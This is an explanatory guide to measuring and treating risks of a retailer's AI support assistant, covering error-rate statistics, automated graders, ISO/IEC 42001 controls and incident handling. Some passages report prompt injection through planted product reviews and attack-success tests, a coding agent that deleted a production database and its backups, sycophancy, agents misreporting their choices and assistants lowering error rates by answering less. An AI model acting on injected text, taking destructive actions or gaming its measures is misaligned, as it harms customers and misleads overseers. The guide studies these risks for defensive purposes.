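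All these figures depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries, but under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. In 9,000 responses to 90 prompts, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses. Leaving out either kind of failure would therefore understate one model's failure rate.

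The retailer has good reason to report false promises and false refusals separately, but separating them makes each estimate less certain. If two of the six errors were false refusals, the estimate would be about 270 false refusals a month, with an interval from about 30 to 960.

### How automated graders bias the rate

The automated grader described earlier catches 90% of errors and flags 1% of good conversations. With 800 real errors a month, it would flag 720 bad conversations and 1,992 good ones, so the apparent error rate would be 1.36%.

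*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that a grader overstates the error rate when errors are rare, because its false alarms outnumber the errors it misses. When errors are common, it misses more errors than it falsely reports, so it understates the rate. For the retailer's grader, false alarms and missed errors cancel out at a true error rate of about 9%.

Instead of correcting the rate, the retailer can adjust the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives this formula, with the grader's error rates estimated from a small set of conversations that people have labelled:

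adjusted limit = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × original limit

For the retailer, the adjusted limit is 1% + 89% × 0.15%, or about 2,270 flags a month. The grader's 2,712 flags exceed that, so the assistant fails. But if the false alarm rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, the adjusted limit would be about 2,870 and the assistant would pass.

The result therefore depends on the labelled set. If the retailer used the 1,500 conversations that people had read to measure the grader's mistakes, the corrected estimate would still be about 800 errors a month, but the interval would run from zero to nearly 2,000. That is wider than the interval from the human readings alone, even though the grader processed every conversation.

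*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders tested gave a more precise estimate than direct evaluation with the same human effort, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Graders help most when about half the answers are wrong, and the retailer's error rate is hopefully lower than that. By the paper's formula, a grader that caught 90% of the retailer's errors would need a false alarm rate below roughly 0.3% to give a more precise estimate than human reading.

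A grader's measured accuracy can also go out of date. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a correction can be biased if current responses differ from those in the labelled set, even when both come from the same model. The paper's proposed checks would not detect this.

### Failures that nobody has seen

None of the 1,500 conversations disclosed another customer's data. The best estimate from the sample is therefore zero, but an interval from zero to zero would be far too narrow. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a large collection meet a description, explains why a sample with no cases still provides an upper bound on the true rate. The higher the true rate, the less likely a sample is to contain no cases. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain none only about once in 23,000 attempts.

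If each conversation has a probability r of containing a disclosure, the probability of finding none in n conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. The ceiling is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.0. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,500 conversations, it gives 0.2%, or 400 disclosures a month. *SignalCount* uses 10% instead of 5%, which would lower the ceiling to about 310, so the retailer should record the confidence level along with the result.

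Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved effect appear more frequent than it is. The retailer's figure of 400 needs the same caution because it is the highest number consistent with the sample, and the true number may well be zero.

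The retailer's limit is fewer than one disclosure a month, or one in 200,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 600,000 conversations (3 × 200,000) without a disclosure to show that the assistant meets this limit. That is all of the assistant's traffic for three months, and staff would need 30,000 hours to read it.

The rule that checks the tool logs covers every conversation, but the reliability of its result depends on how well it detects disclosures. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many people the researchers observed and for how long. The retailer's rule checks only order records, so it would miss an address that an employee had accidentally pasted into a help page. If the rule caught only half of all disclosures, the retailer would need 1.2 million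 clean conversations, or six months of traffic.

Testing the parts separately would take far fewer tests if the parts failed independently. Suppose a disclosure happens only if the order lookup returns the wrong record and a filter then fails to block it. With 1,500 clean tests of each part, the retailer could put an upper bound of 0.2% on each failure rate. If the failures were independent, the combined rate would be at most about 0.0004%, which is within the limit. But the parts may fail together, for instance if both rely on the same wrong customer number. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not assume independence, but under it the retailer would again need 600,000 clean tests, divided between the two parts.

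Tests before launch have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no failures should lower the odds that a harm occurs at a given rate rather than at half that rate. When the given rate is 1%, 458 prompts without a failure reduce the odds by a factor of ten. When it is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 such prompts cannot halve them. At the retailer's limit for disclosures, 0.0005%, 100,000 such prompts would reduce the odds by only about a fifth.

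Kaur still sees a use for such tests. At a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For much rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The retailer could, for example, examine what determines whose records the order lookup returns.

### What a five-by-five matrix hides

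Many organisations rate their risks without any of these calculations. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores and rank the risks by the result. Suppose the retailer scores likelihood as 5 for anything that happens more than 100 times a month and 1 for anything that happens less than once a year. It scores severity as 2 for a loss of up to €200 to one person and 4 for putting one person in danger.

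| | Wrong refund statements | Disclosures of another customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Found in 1,500 conversations | 6 | 0 |
| Monthly number the sample allows | 290 to 1,740 | 0 to 400 |
| Monthly limit | 300 | Less than 1 |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Severity score | 2 | 4 |
| Risk score | 10 | 4 to 20 |

For refund errors, the matrix doesn't show whether the assistant meets its limit. The risk score is 10 whether there are 110 errors a month or 11,000. If the retailer cut monthly errors from 800 to 110, customers would be much better off, but the score would not change.

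The matrix doesn't show how little evidence there is about disclosures. Staff who have never seen a disclosure will probably give it a likelihood of 1, so it scores 4 and ranks below refund errors, but the sample is equally compatible with a score of 20. A single severity score also doesn't show how much disclosures differ.

Multiplying the scores can also give very different risks the same result. An event that happened a few times a year and killed someone might score 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a product of 10, the same as the refund errors.

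Some newer scoring systems for AI have similarly wide bands. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) converts test results into five bands. By default, the best band covers error rates from zero to just under 5%, so the retailer could have 9,800 wrong refund statements a month and still be in it. The framework has two useful safeguards that a risk matrix could adopt. It requires a confidence interval for every score, and some severe results override the others. For example, an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more puts the whole safety dimension in the lowest band.

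A matrix is still useful before launch, when the retailer has no conversations to sample. Managers can use it to compare the assistant's failures with a warehouse fire or a late delivery, and they can discuss it without learning statistics. A figure such as €4,800 can also look more precise than it is, since the 5% used to calculate it may be a guess. A rough ranking is probably enough when the retailer only needs to decide which of thirty risks to study first.

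The retailer can make its matrix less misleading by using its own limits as the boundaries between bands. If a likelihood of 5 began at 300 refund errors a month, bringing the errors within the limit would lower the score. Staff should also enter a range when the evidence allows one, as in the table, and rank the risk by its upper end until they know more. They should use the counts to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

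### Attacks, repeated errors and model updates

An estimate from past conversations applies to the next 200,000 only if they resemble the last 200,000. Attackers make this unlikely because, unlike ordinary customers, they look for the wording most likely to work and keep trying. If a hidden instruction succeeds 1% of the time, someone who plants 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Other people can then copy the one that worked, so three months without a successful attack are only weak evidence that there won't be one in the fourth.

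As Kaur points out, an attack success rate depends not only on the model but also on the method of attack, the scoring rule, how testers choose their attempts and what they assume about the attacker. A method with a high success rate may still be poor at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. In an illustration with invented figures, a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. If the method succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attack provides no evidence of safety.

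For prompt injection, the retailer should record which attacks it tried, how often and with what result. To judge likelihood, it should also consider who can place text where the assistant will read it and what they could gain. A false helpline number in a product review could earn a fraudster a lot of money, so the retailer should expect attempts even if it has not seen any.

Monthly error totals vary more when a single mistake misleads many customers. If the 800 wrong refund statements came from unrelated mistakes, most months would have between about 740 and 860. If they came instead from about ten outdated help pages a month, each misleading 80 customers, the average would be the same, but 300 errors in one month and 1,300 in another would be unsurprising. Because staff chose the conversations at random, the interval of 290 to 1,740 still applies to the average of the three months they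 sampled, but it does not show how much next month might differ.

Combining the months can be wrong if the model was updated during them. Suppose one of the six errors occurred in the first month, one in the second and four in the third, and the supplier changed the model at the start of the third. The third month alone gives an estimate of 1,600 errors a month, with an interval from about 440 to 4,100. This interval is entirely above the limit, unlike the interval for the three months combined. But the increase could be due to chance. If the error rate had not changed, four or more of the six errors would fall in the last month about one time in ten. The retailer should rerun its fixed refund questions and read more conversations from after the update.

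Updates are even more of a problem for disclosures. Collecting 600,000 clean conversations takes three months, so if the supplier changes the model every two months, the retailer can never collect enough for one version. The older conversations may still be useful evidence, because the order lookup is the software firm's code and a new model may not affect it. A change to the lookup would be a much stronger reason to start collecting again.

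### Following a changing risk with CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a way to update risk estimates continually while a system is in use. It defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The retailer's €4,800 is a simple example. The paper's model is meant to infer the sources of risk from the system's observed behaviour.

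CENTRY treats the system as a black box and estimates four hidden quantities using only the system's inputs, its outputs and a record of earlier interventions. One quantity follows the interaction and can change quickly. The other three change slowly and represent the risks from the system's data, hardware and model.

The model repeatedly predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, infers which hidden quantities could explain it and updates its own parameters. It also assigns separate risk ratings to the data, hardware and model and compares them with set thresholds. If a rating is too high, CENTRY can intervene, for example by disabling a source of documents. The model can learn which behaviour points to which cause by training on records of earlier incidents and experiments.

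Banerjee and Raju have tested this only in a worked example with assumed numbers. In it, an assistant tells a clinician that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. CENTRY had assigned a probability of 4% to a confident answer with no source, so the answer's surprise is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5. The data component's risk rating is then 0.977, against a threshold of 0.3, while the ratings for hardware and the model stay below 0.04. CENTRY disables the less reliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that these changes will lower the data rating to about 0.02.

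The example shows how the calculations fit together, but it cannot show that CENTRY would find the right cause in a real system, because Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities that point to the data as the cause. They say that the numbers are not evidence of effectiveness, and they have not yet validated the model experimentally.

They also prove many mathematical guarantees, including bounds on false alarms and on the time CENTRY takes to detect a change. These hold only under conditions such as accurate calibration and effective interventions. Identifying the cause also requires faults in the data, hardware and model to affect behaviour in distinguishable ways. That may be difficult for the retailer, since a missing help page and a changed model can produce the same wrong answer.

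The three sources of risk leave out much of what can go wrong with a support assistant. CENTRY covers outside tools, human supervision and the setting where people use the system only indirectly, although Banerjee and Raju say that others could add them. The rating of 0.977 in their example is the probability that a hidden quantity is above zero, so the retailer would need to do further work to compare it with a limit of 300 errors a month.

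An answer can also be wrong without being surprising. If the assistant has wrongly promised 60-day returns since launch, CENTRY will predict more such promises. It would still calculate the risk ratings, but it would be unlikely to raise them without earlier evidence that such answers cause harm. Someone who knows the returns policy therefore still has to read the conversations.

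## Choosing treatments and checking that they work

The retailer's best estimate of 800 wrong refund statements a month is far above its limit of 300, so it has to treat the risk. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define a process for this, with the following steps:

1. Select treatment options.
2. Determine all the controls needed to carry them out.
3. Compare those controls with Annex A to make sure that nothing necessary is missing, and add controls from elsewhere if Annex A is not enough.
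4. Consider the guidance in Annex B on putting the controls into practice.
5. Write a statement of applicability.
6. Write a treatment plan.
7. Obtain approval from the designated management for the plan and for the residual risks.

An option is a general decision, such as making wrong refund statements less likely. A control is a measure that carries out that decision, such as software that compares every return period the assistant mentions with the returns policy.

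Annex A lists 38 controls, most of which call for policies, documents, processes or assigned responsibilities. The retailer could learn from the comparison that it has no process for dealing with suppliers. Annex A has no control for checking refund answers before customers see them, so the retailer has to find out through its own risk assessment that nobody does this.

The statement of applicability lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation can exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it or because no outside rule requires it. In a note to the definition, ISO/IEC adds that the statement must reflect all identified risks as well as the controls that address them, so each justification should name a risk. Part of the retailer's statement might look like this:

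| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.4 Quality of data for AI systems | Include | One outdated help page can mislead everyone who asks about it |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Exclude | The retailer trains no model, and its risk assessment found no need |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Include | The supplier can change the model without notice |
| Refund check (retailer's own) | Include | Wrong refund statements exceed the limit |
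| Order lookup restricted to the logged-in customer (retailer's own) | Include | Sampling cannot show that disclosures stay within the limit |

Control A.7.4 covers data used to operate a system, including the help pages, as well as training data. A retailer that trains no model could easily exclude the control by mistake, assuming that it covers only training data.

The statement records which controls an organisation has chosen and why, but not how well they work. The manager who accepts the residual risk needs that information too. ISO/IEC doesn't specify how senior this manager must be. The retailer should choose someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on the number of automated chats.

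### Ranking the measures

Clause 6.1.3 requires "appropriate" options but does not rank them. CEN-CENELEC's European draft prEN 18228 includes a hierarchy of risk control. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the hierarchy's three stages: providers start with inherently safe design, then add protective measures, and rely on user information and training only as a last resort.

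For the recalled heater, a safe design would be an assistant that passes every product safety question to staff. A protective measure would be a filter that checks its answers against the list of recalls. User information would be a line under the chat telling customers to check the manufacturer's website. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer could choose that line alone if a manager accepted the remaining risk, and an auditor who objected would have to argue that the choice was not appropriate. The same choice would be much harder to defend under the hierarchy.

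A company that rents a model cannot redesign it, but it can decide which questions the assistant takes, what the assistant reads and which tools it has. Instructions in the system prompt are harder to classify, but it is safer to treat them as a protective measure than as part of the design, because the model can fail to follow them.

According to VDE, a provider may not place a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable. It is useful to evaluate this overall risk as well as each individual risk, because treatments can interfere with each other. For example, if the retailer sends thousands of doubtful refund answers to the same staff who handle product safety questions, a customer with a dangerous heater will wait longer for a reply.

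### What the treatments change

Most treatments help with only some of the failure modes, and they act at different points:

| Failure mode | Weaken the source | Stop the failure before it does harm | Limit the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Supply approved text, and refuse subjects it does not cover | Check stated periods and sums against the policy | Honour mistaken promises up to a fixed sum |
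| Sycophancy | Send disputes about past promises to staff | Check the customer's claim against the order record | Correct the answer the same day |
| Prompt injection | Stop the assistant from reading product reviews | Allow only approved phone numbers in answers | Give the assistant few tools |
| Data disclosure | Remove home addresses from the order lookup | Compare the record's owner with the logged-in customer | Tell the affected customer quickly |
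| Change after a model update | Pin the model version | Test the new version before switching | Return to the old version |
| Serving faults | Require service levels from the supplier | Reject answers that are empty or cut short | Pass the customer to staff |
| Harmful tool actions | Remove tools the assistant does not need | Require human approval | Cap the sums and keep actions reversible |

Pinning means continuing to use a particular version of the model after the supplier releases a new one. This gives the retailer time to test the new version, but it also keeps the old version's faults, and the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version. A service can also change while its version name stays the same, so the retailer still needs its morning test.

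General warnings to users do little to improve the figures in any of these columns. A notice that "answers may be wrong" does not reduce the 800 wrong refund statements, and it leaves customers to find them. A link to the returns policy beside each refund answer is more useful, but Air Canada still had to pay after its chatbot gave a wrong answer with a link to the correct rule.

Narrowing what the assistant does is the most reliable treatment, but it makes the assistant less useful. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that sorts customers' cases and passes some to people. Over 90% of the cases it passed on needed a person (precision), and it passed on over 90% of the cases that needed one (recall). If 500 customers a month asked the retailer's assistant about product safety, and all of them should be passed to a person, a recall of 90% would still leave the assistant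 answering 50 of them.

### Grounding and instructions

The obvious first treatment for the refund errors is to add the missing returns policy to the help pages. Having a model answer from supplied text is called grounding. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that grounding reduces invented content but does not eliminate it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve text for a model, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools. That result is older and probably a poor guide to current models, but the survey's explanations for such errors still apply to the retailer. The retrieved passage may be on the right topic but lack the necessary fact, documents may contradict each other, or the model may miss something in the middle of a long text. The retailer can prevent some of these errors by deleting old policy pages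 when it adds new ones.

Written rules also have a limited effect. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks where they could not see the facts they needed to follow company policy. Adding general rules to the system prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of 300 risky runs. The retailer's assistant would have the same difficulty applying a rule against refunds for opened goods if the order record did not show whether the customer had opened the box.

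The size of an improvement can depend on the unit of measurement. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), prompt instructions cut the average number of fabrications per output by 86%, from 6.80 to 0.92, but half of the outputs still contained at least one. The retailer's limit applies to conversations, so the retailer should count how many still contain an error.

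### Checks on the output

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a simple check in simulated retail and airline customer service. After each task, the same model read up to eight of the latest messages and decided whether the task was complete. In retail, the check rejected 83 of 137 incorrect results (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The share of tasks that the system wrongly accepted as complete fell from 57% to 21%, and the check cost less than one cent per task.

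In the smaller airline trial, the check also rejected 61% of incorrect results, but it withheld 7 of 17 correct ones (41%). A false alarm rate from another company's assistant may therefore not apply to a retailer's own. The agents completed only about 40% of the retail tasks correctly, so these figures are also a poor guide to an assistant that is nearly always right.

The check had no access to the order database and ran only after the agent had acted. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rejection can leave a refund or cancellation in place. If an agent pays refunds, a check on it needs to run before the payment.

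*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that, across four versions of a system, only 45% to 51% of the factual claims that an automated checker flagged were real hallucinations. The others included mistakes by the checker and differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. The best version caught 47 of 59 entries that contained a real hallucination, or about 80%.

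Some correction methods remove errors by removing most of the answer. *Phantom Merge* (2026) studied agents that choose one option but tell the user about another. This happened in 52.4% of telecom tasks, 20.1% of airline tasks and 3.1% of retail tasks. One method of deleting doubtful claims reduced the retail rate to 0.1%, but its answers contained only 37% as many claims as the originals. Two other methods reduced the rate to between 0% and 0.5% in all three settings but left almost no claims. An assistant could also meet the retailer's limit on wrong refund statements by not answering customers.

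For this reason, the retailer needs to measure how often the assistant helps as well as how often it is wrong. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer support agents, warns that an agent can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering less, asking more questions or handing customers to staff. The study therefore also measures whether the outcome meets the customer's actual need.

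Accuracy alone is also a misleading measure of a check. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports 96% to 98% accuracy for its guardrails, but only 0.4% of the retailer's conversations contain a wrong refund statement, so a check that never flagged anything would be 99.6% accurate. A check that caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of sound conversations would be far more useful, but only 97.9% accurate.

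### Human approval and limits on tools

Human approval often catches less than organisations expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the study's vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

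Anthropic published these figures when it announced it was making the automated check the default. The testers may also have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is a strong reason not to ask people for approval too often. Users rejected 39% of the tool's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people may pay more attention to decisions that seem important. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

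Reviewers can miss errors even when checking text is their main task. In the hiring study, human review reduced the number of fabrications per output by 59%, but 75% of outputs still contained at least one, compared with 96.7% before review. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* suggests showing reviewers where the text differs from the source. The retailer could show the relevant policy line beside each doubtful answer. If it later let the assistant pay refunds, it could require approval only for large sums and occasionally insert a wrong request to see whether staff notice.

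Limits on tools work even when nobody is paying attention. Some are fixed rules, such as a lookup that can return only the logged-in customer's orders. *AgentGuardian* (2026) instead learns limits from samples of an agent's behaviour. It detected 18 of 20 policy violations in two applications but also blocked some legitimate actions, half of which had unusually long inputs or processing times. A fixed rule is better for the order lookup because the retailer already knows which records each customer may see.

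The choice of model may matter more than the controls around it. Anthropic commissioned a test of coding agents in July 2026 that used 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. Against three Claude models, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without an automated check and never succeeded with it. A comparable check reduced the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted them to one of these systems might do better.

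### The retailer's refund check

When the retailer replayed the question about opened appliances with the returns policy added, one of the 20 answers was wrong. The true error rate for this question could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and other refund questions may behave differently. The retailer therefore assumes there are still 800 errors a month when it plans its next control.

The control is a check that screens each answer before the customer sees it. It catches 80% of wrong refund statements, which reduces the number that reach customers from 800 a month to 160. It also wrongly stops 2% of the 199,200 sound conversations, or about 4,000. Staff therefore have to read about 4,600 stopped conversations a month, of which only one in seven contains an error. At three minutes each, this takes about 231 hours, which is more than one full-time job.

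Better help pages would barely reduce this work. If they halved the errors to 400, the check would miss only 80, but it would still stop about 4,000 conversations with no errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest judging whether a control is worthwhile by adding the value of any extra successes to the losses avoided, then subtracting the control's cost. The retailer estimated earlier that a wrong statement costs customers €6 on average, so preventing 640 errors a month saves them €3,840. If staff time costs €25 an hour, reading the stopped conversations costs about €5,800. The check would break even only if each error cost about €9.

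This calculation leaves out complaints, legal claims and the staff time now spent correcting errors. It also treats a euro lost by a customer as equal to a euro spent by the retailer, which makes it tempting to let customers bear the losses. The limit of 300 applies even if the check costs more than it saves, but the retailer then has good reason to look for a cheaper check.

It could run the check only on conversations about refunds. If these were one in ten and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, staff would receive about 380 false alarms. The actual number would probably be higher, because a refund check is likely to raise most of its false alarms in refund conversations anyway.

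A more promising change is to automatically replace each doubtful statement with the exact wording of the policy. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares this repair with deleting or rewriting unsupported claims, and notes that source text stays close to the evidence but can read awkwardly. Most false alarms would then only give the customer an awkward sentence. But the wording has to suit the question, because a customer with a faulty kettle needs a different rule from one who has changed their mind. The retailer could use automatic replacement for simple returns and keep sending questions about faulty goods to staff.

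### Checking that the treatment works

The figure of 160 is still a prediction. Clause 8.3 of the ISO/IEC standard requires an organisation to carry out its treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. If a treatment does not work, the organisation must review it and update the plan.

The retailer can first test the check on known errors. If it catches 80 of 100 wrong refund statements, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, so roughly 100 to 230 of the 800 errors would get through. These known errors should come from real conversations, because errors that staff invent may be easier to catch. As with the automated grader, the retailer should repeat this test after a model update.

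The estimate of 800 is also uncertain. If the true number were 1,740, the top of the earlier interval, a check that caught 80% would let about 350 errors through, which is above the limit. The retailer therefore needs to sample conversations as customers saw them, after the check and any correction by staff.

If staff read 1,500 such conversations chosen at random and find one wrong refund statement, the best estimate is about 130 errors a month. The upper bound, by the same interval method as before, is about 740, so the sample is too small to show that the assistant meets the limit of 300.

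If staff read 15,000 conversations and find twelve errors, the best estimate rises to 160 errors a month, but the upper bound falls to about 280. This result does support the claim that the assistant meets the limit, even though its estimated error rate is slightly higher. Reading that many conversations would take 750 hours. If one conversation in ten concerns refunds and the errors occur only there, staff could read 1,500 refund conversations in 75 hours, and finding twelve errors would give about the same upper bound.

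*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a similar sequence for support agents. A new model first enters an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of customers. If it succeeds, people review live conversations, with a target of critical errors in fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments. The retailer's limit of 0.15% of conversations is much stricter, though the two figures count different things. During its trial, the retailer should also record how many customers wait for staff, how long they wait and how many give up.

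The manager can then accept a specific residual risk of about 160 wrong refund statements a month (plausibly between 80 and 280) for the current model and check. The record should separate false promises from false refusals and include a date for the next review. It should also explain how staff will find the remaining errors, since the support team can correct only those it knows about.

The retailer can't produce a comparable figure for disclosures of another customer's data, because it would need 600,000 conversations without a disclosure to show that it meets its limit. The manager therefore has to rely mainly on evidence about the design, including the restricted order lookup, the removal of home addresses and tests that try to retrieve the wrong customer's record. The manager should document this reliance and the ways a disclosure could still happen, such as an employee pasting an address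 into a help page.

### What organisations do after a public failure

Companies rarely publish how they treat AI risks, but news reports give some idea of what happens after a failure becomes public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases and used one news article for each. The language model GPT-5-mini extracted the reported responses and found none in 2,803 entries. It then classified 6,893 of the rest, assigning each up to five of 32 response types.

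The types extend *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a taxonomy built from 831 measures that existing frameworks recommend. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types, and at least one of these appears in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database. The main groups of added types are:

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, law enforcement or regulators | 34–45% |
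| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, other payments or market restrictions | 13–16% |
| Training and support for people | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The classification seems reasonably consistent. Two people separately labelled 300 entries, and both used 66% of the labels that either used. The model's overlap with each person was higher, at 76% and 81%. However, the people and the model saw only the names of the types, so their agreement does not show that they followed the definitions.

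The larger problem is selective news coverage. Newspapers are more likely to report a lawsuit or a fine than a corrected help page, so the table probably overstates legal action and understates technical repairs. They also rarely report an organization's silence, which makes avoidance look less common than it is. Some incidents appear in more than one database, and the classification counts announced plans as responses even if nobody carried them out. Popchanovska and colleagues did not assess whether any response reduced harm, so the retailer cannot use the shares to choose a treatment.

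Their account of the Air Canada case shows how a response can leave part of the risk untreated. The airline said it would update its chatbot, which could protect later customers, but it did not grant Moffatt the refund.

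## Correcting causes, reporting incidents and auditing the process

The retailer has accepted a residual risk of about 160 wrong refund statements a month, but it still has to decide what to do when it finds one. At the least, staff give the customer the right answer. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires more when the failure is a nonconformity, meaning that the organisation has not met a requirement of the standard, the law or its own rules. The organisation must then control and correct the problem, deal with the consequences, and evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause so that the problem does not recur or occur elsewhere.

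Corrective action removes the cause of a failure. Giving one customer the right return period is only a correction, because the next customer may get the same wrong answer.

The retailer cannot investigate the cause of every wrong statement. ISO/IEC requires corrective action to be appropriate to the effects of the nonconformity, so the retailer can use a simple rule to decide when to investigate. It already investigates when errors reach 200 a month and after any disclosure of customer data, and it now also investigates when several errors look alike. Staff correct the remaining errors, record them and look for patterns once a month.

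### A false refusal, from complaint to closed case

Suppose that on 1 June the software firm edits the assistant's instructions to ask for shorter answers, and the supplier updates the model on the same day. Until then, the assistant told customers that the 30-day limit on returns did not apply to faulty goods. Now it sometimes leaves this out. For example, it tells the owner of a broken four-month-old kettle only that returns are possible within 30 days. The refund check lets the answer through because the policy does contain a 30-day period. On 12 June, a customer complains.

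The retailer works through seven steps. ISO/IEC does not set them out in this form, but each helps to meet one or more of its clauses and controls:

| Step | Relevant clauses and controls |
|---|---|
| Contain the failure | 10.2 (control and correct it), 8.1 (act on the effects of unintended changes) |
| Preserve the evidence | 10.2 (document the nature of the nonconformity), A.6.2.8 (event logs) |
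| Find the people it harmed and tell them | 10.2 (deal with the consequences), A.8.4 (communicate incidents to users) |
| Find the cause | 10.2 (determine the causes and look for similar cases) |
| Correct the cause | 10.2 (implement any action needed) |
| Check that the correction works | 10.2 (review effectiveness), 9.1 (monitor and measure) |
| Reassess the risk and update the register | 8.2 (risk assessment), 9.3 (management review) |

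Staff contain this failure by taking over all questions about faulty goods, about 67 a day. They could turn off the whole assistant, but that would leave thousands of customers a day without answers about deliveries.

Many organisations have not worked out how they would do either. In a 2026 poll, ISACA, a professional association, asked digital trust professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of those polled, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise in responding to AI incidents. The retailer could run such an exercise in an afternoon by raising a false alarm and timing how long staff take to redirect the questions.

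A response within half an hour is fast enough for a wrong answer about kettles, but some failures finish before anyone can react. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. To contain a failure like that, limits on the agent's access have to be in place beforehand.

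Containment can also destroy evidence. If the software firm restores the old instructions by overwriting the new ones, nobody can later test the wording that was in use. Unless people are in danger, someone should first take a few minutes to copy the current state, including the conversation, the instructions, the model version and settings, the help-page extracts, the tool calls and the result of the refund check. The retailer should also immediately ask the supplier and the software firm to keep their logs, since both may delete them on a schedule.

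Next, staff look for everyone who may have received the same answer. They spend 40 hours reading the assistant's 800 or so conversations about faulty goods from those twelve days and find 140 wrong refusals. Adding the 160 or so errors the retailer expects in a normal month brings June's total to about 300, which is the limit.

The daily alarm did not sound because it counts only errors that somebody has found. A search for "faulty" may also miss a customer who wrote "my kettle won't switch on".

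Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users. The guidance in Annex B recommends that the plan specify which incidents to communicate, when, to which authorities and in how much detail. The retailer writes to all 140 customers, tells them that the answer was wrong and explains how to claim. Twenty-one of them, none of whom had complained, have already thrown the product away or paid for a repair. Their average cost was €120, so the retailer owes them about €2,520.

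Employees may notice a problem like this before customers do. Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. A developer at the software firm who thinks the shorter answers omit too much should know whom to tell and be able to tell them without risking the contract.

### Finding a cause when the answers vary

An employee who receives the complaint will probably test it by typing the customer's question into the assistant. If the assistant gives the wrong answer 18% of the time, there is a 37% chance that five attempts will all produce the right answer, and the employee might then close the complaint as impossible to reproduce. With 20 attempts, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 2%. If a fault appears only 2% of the time, the employee would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

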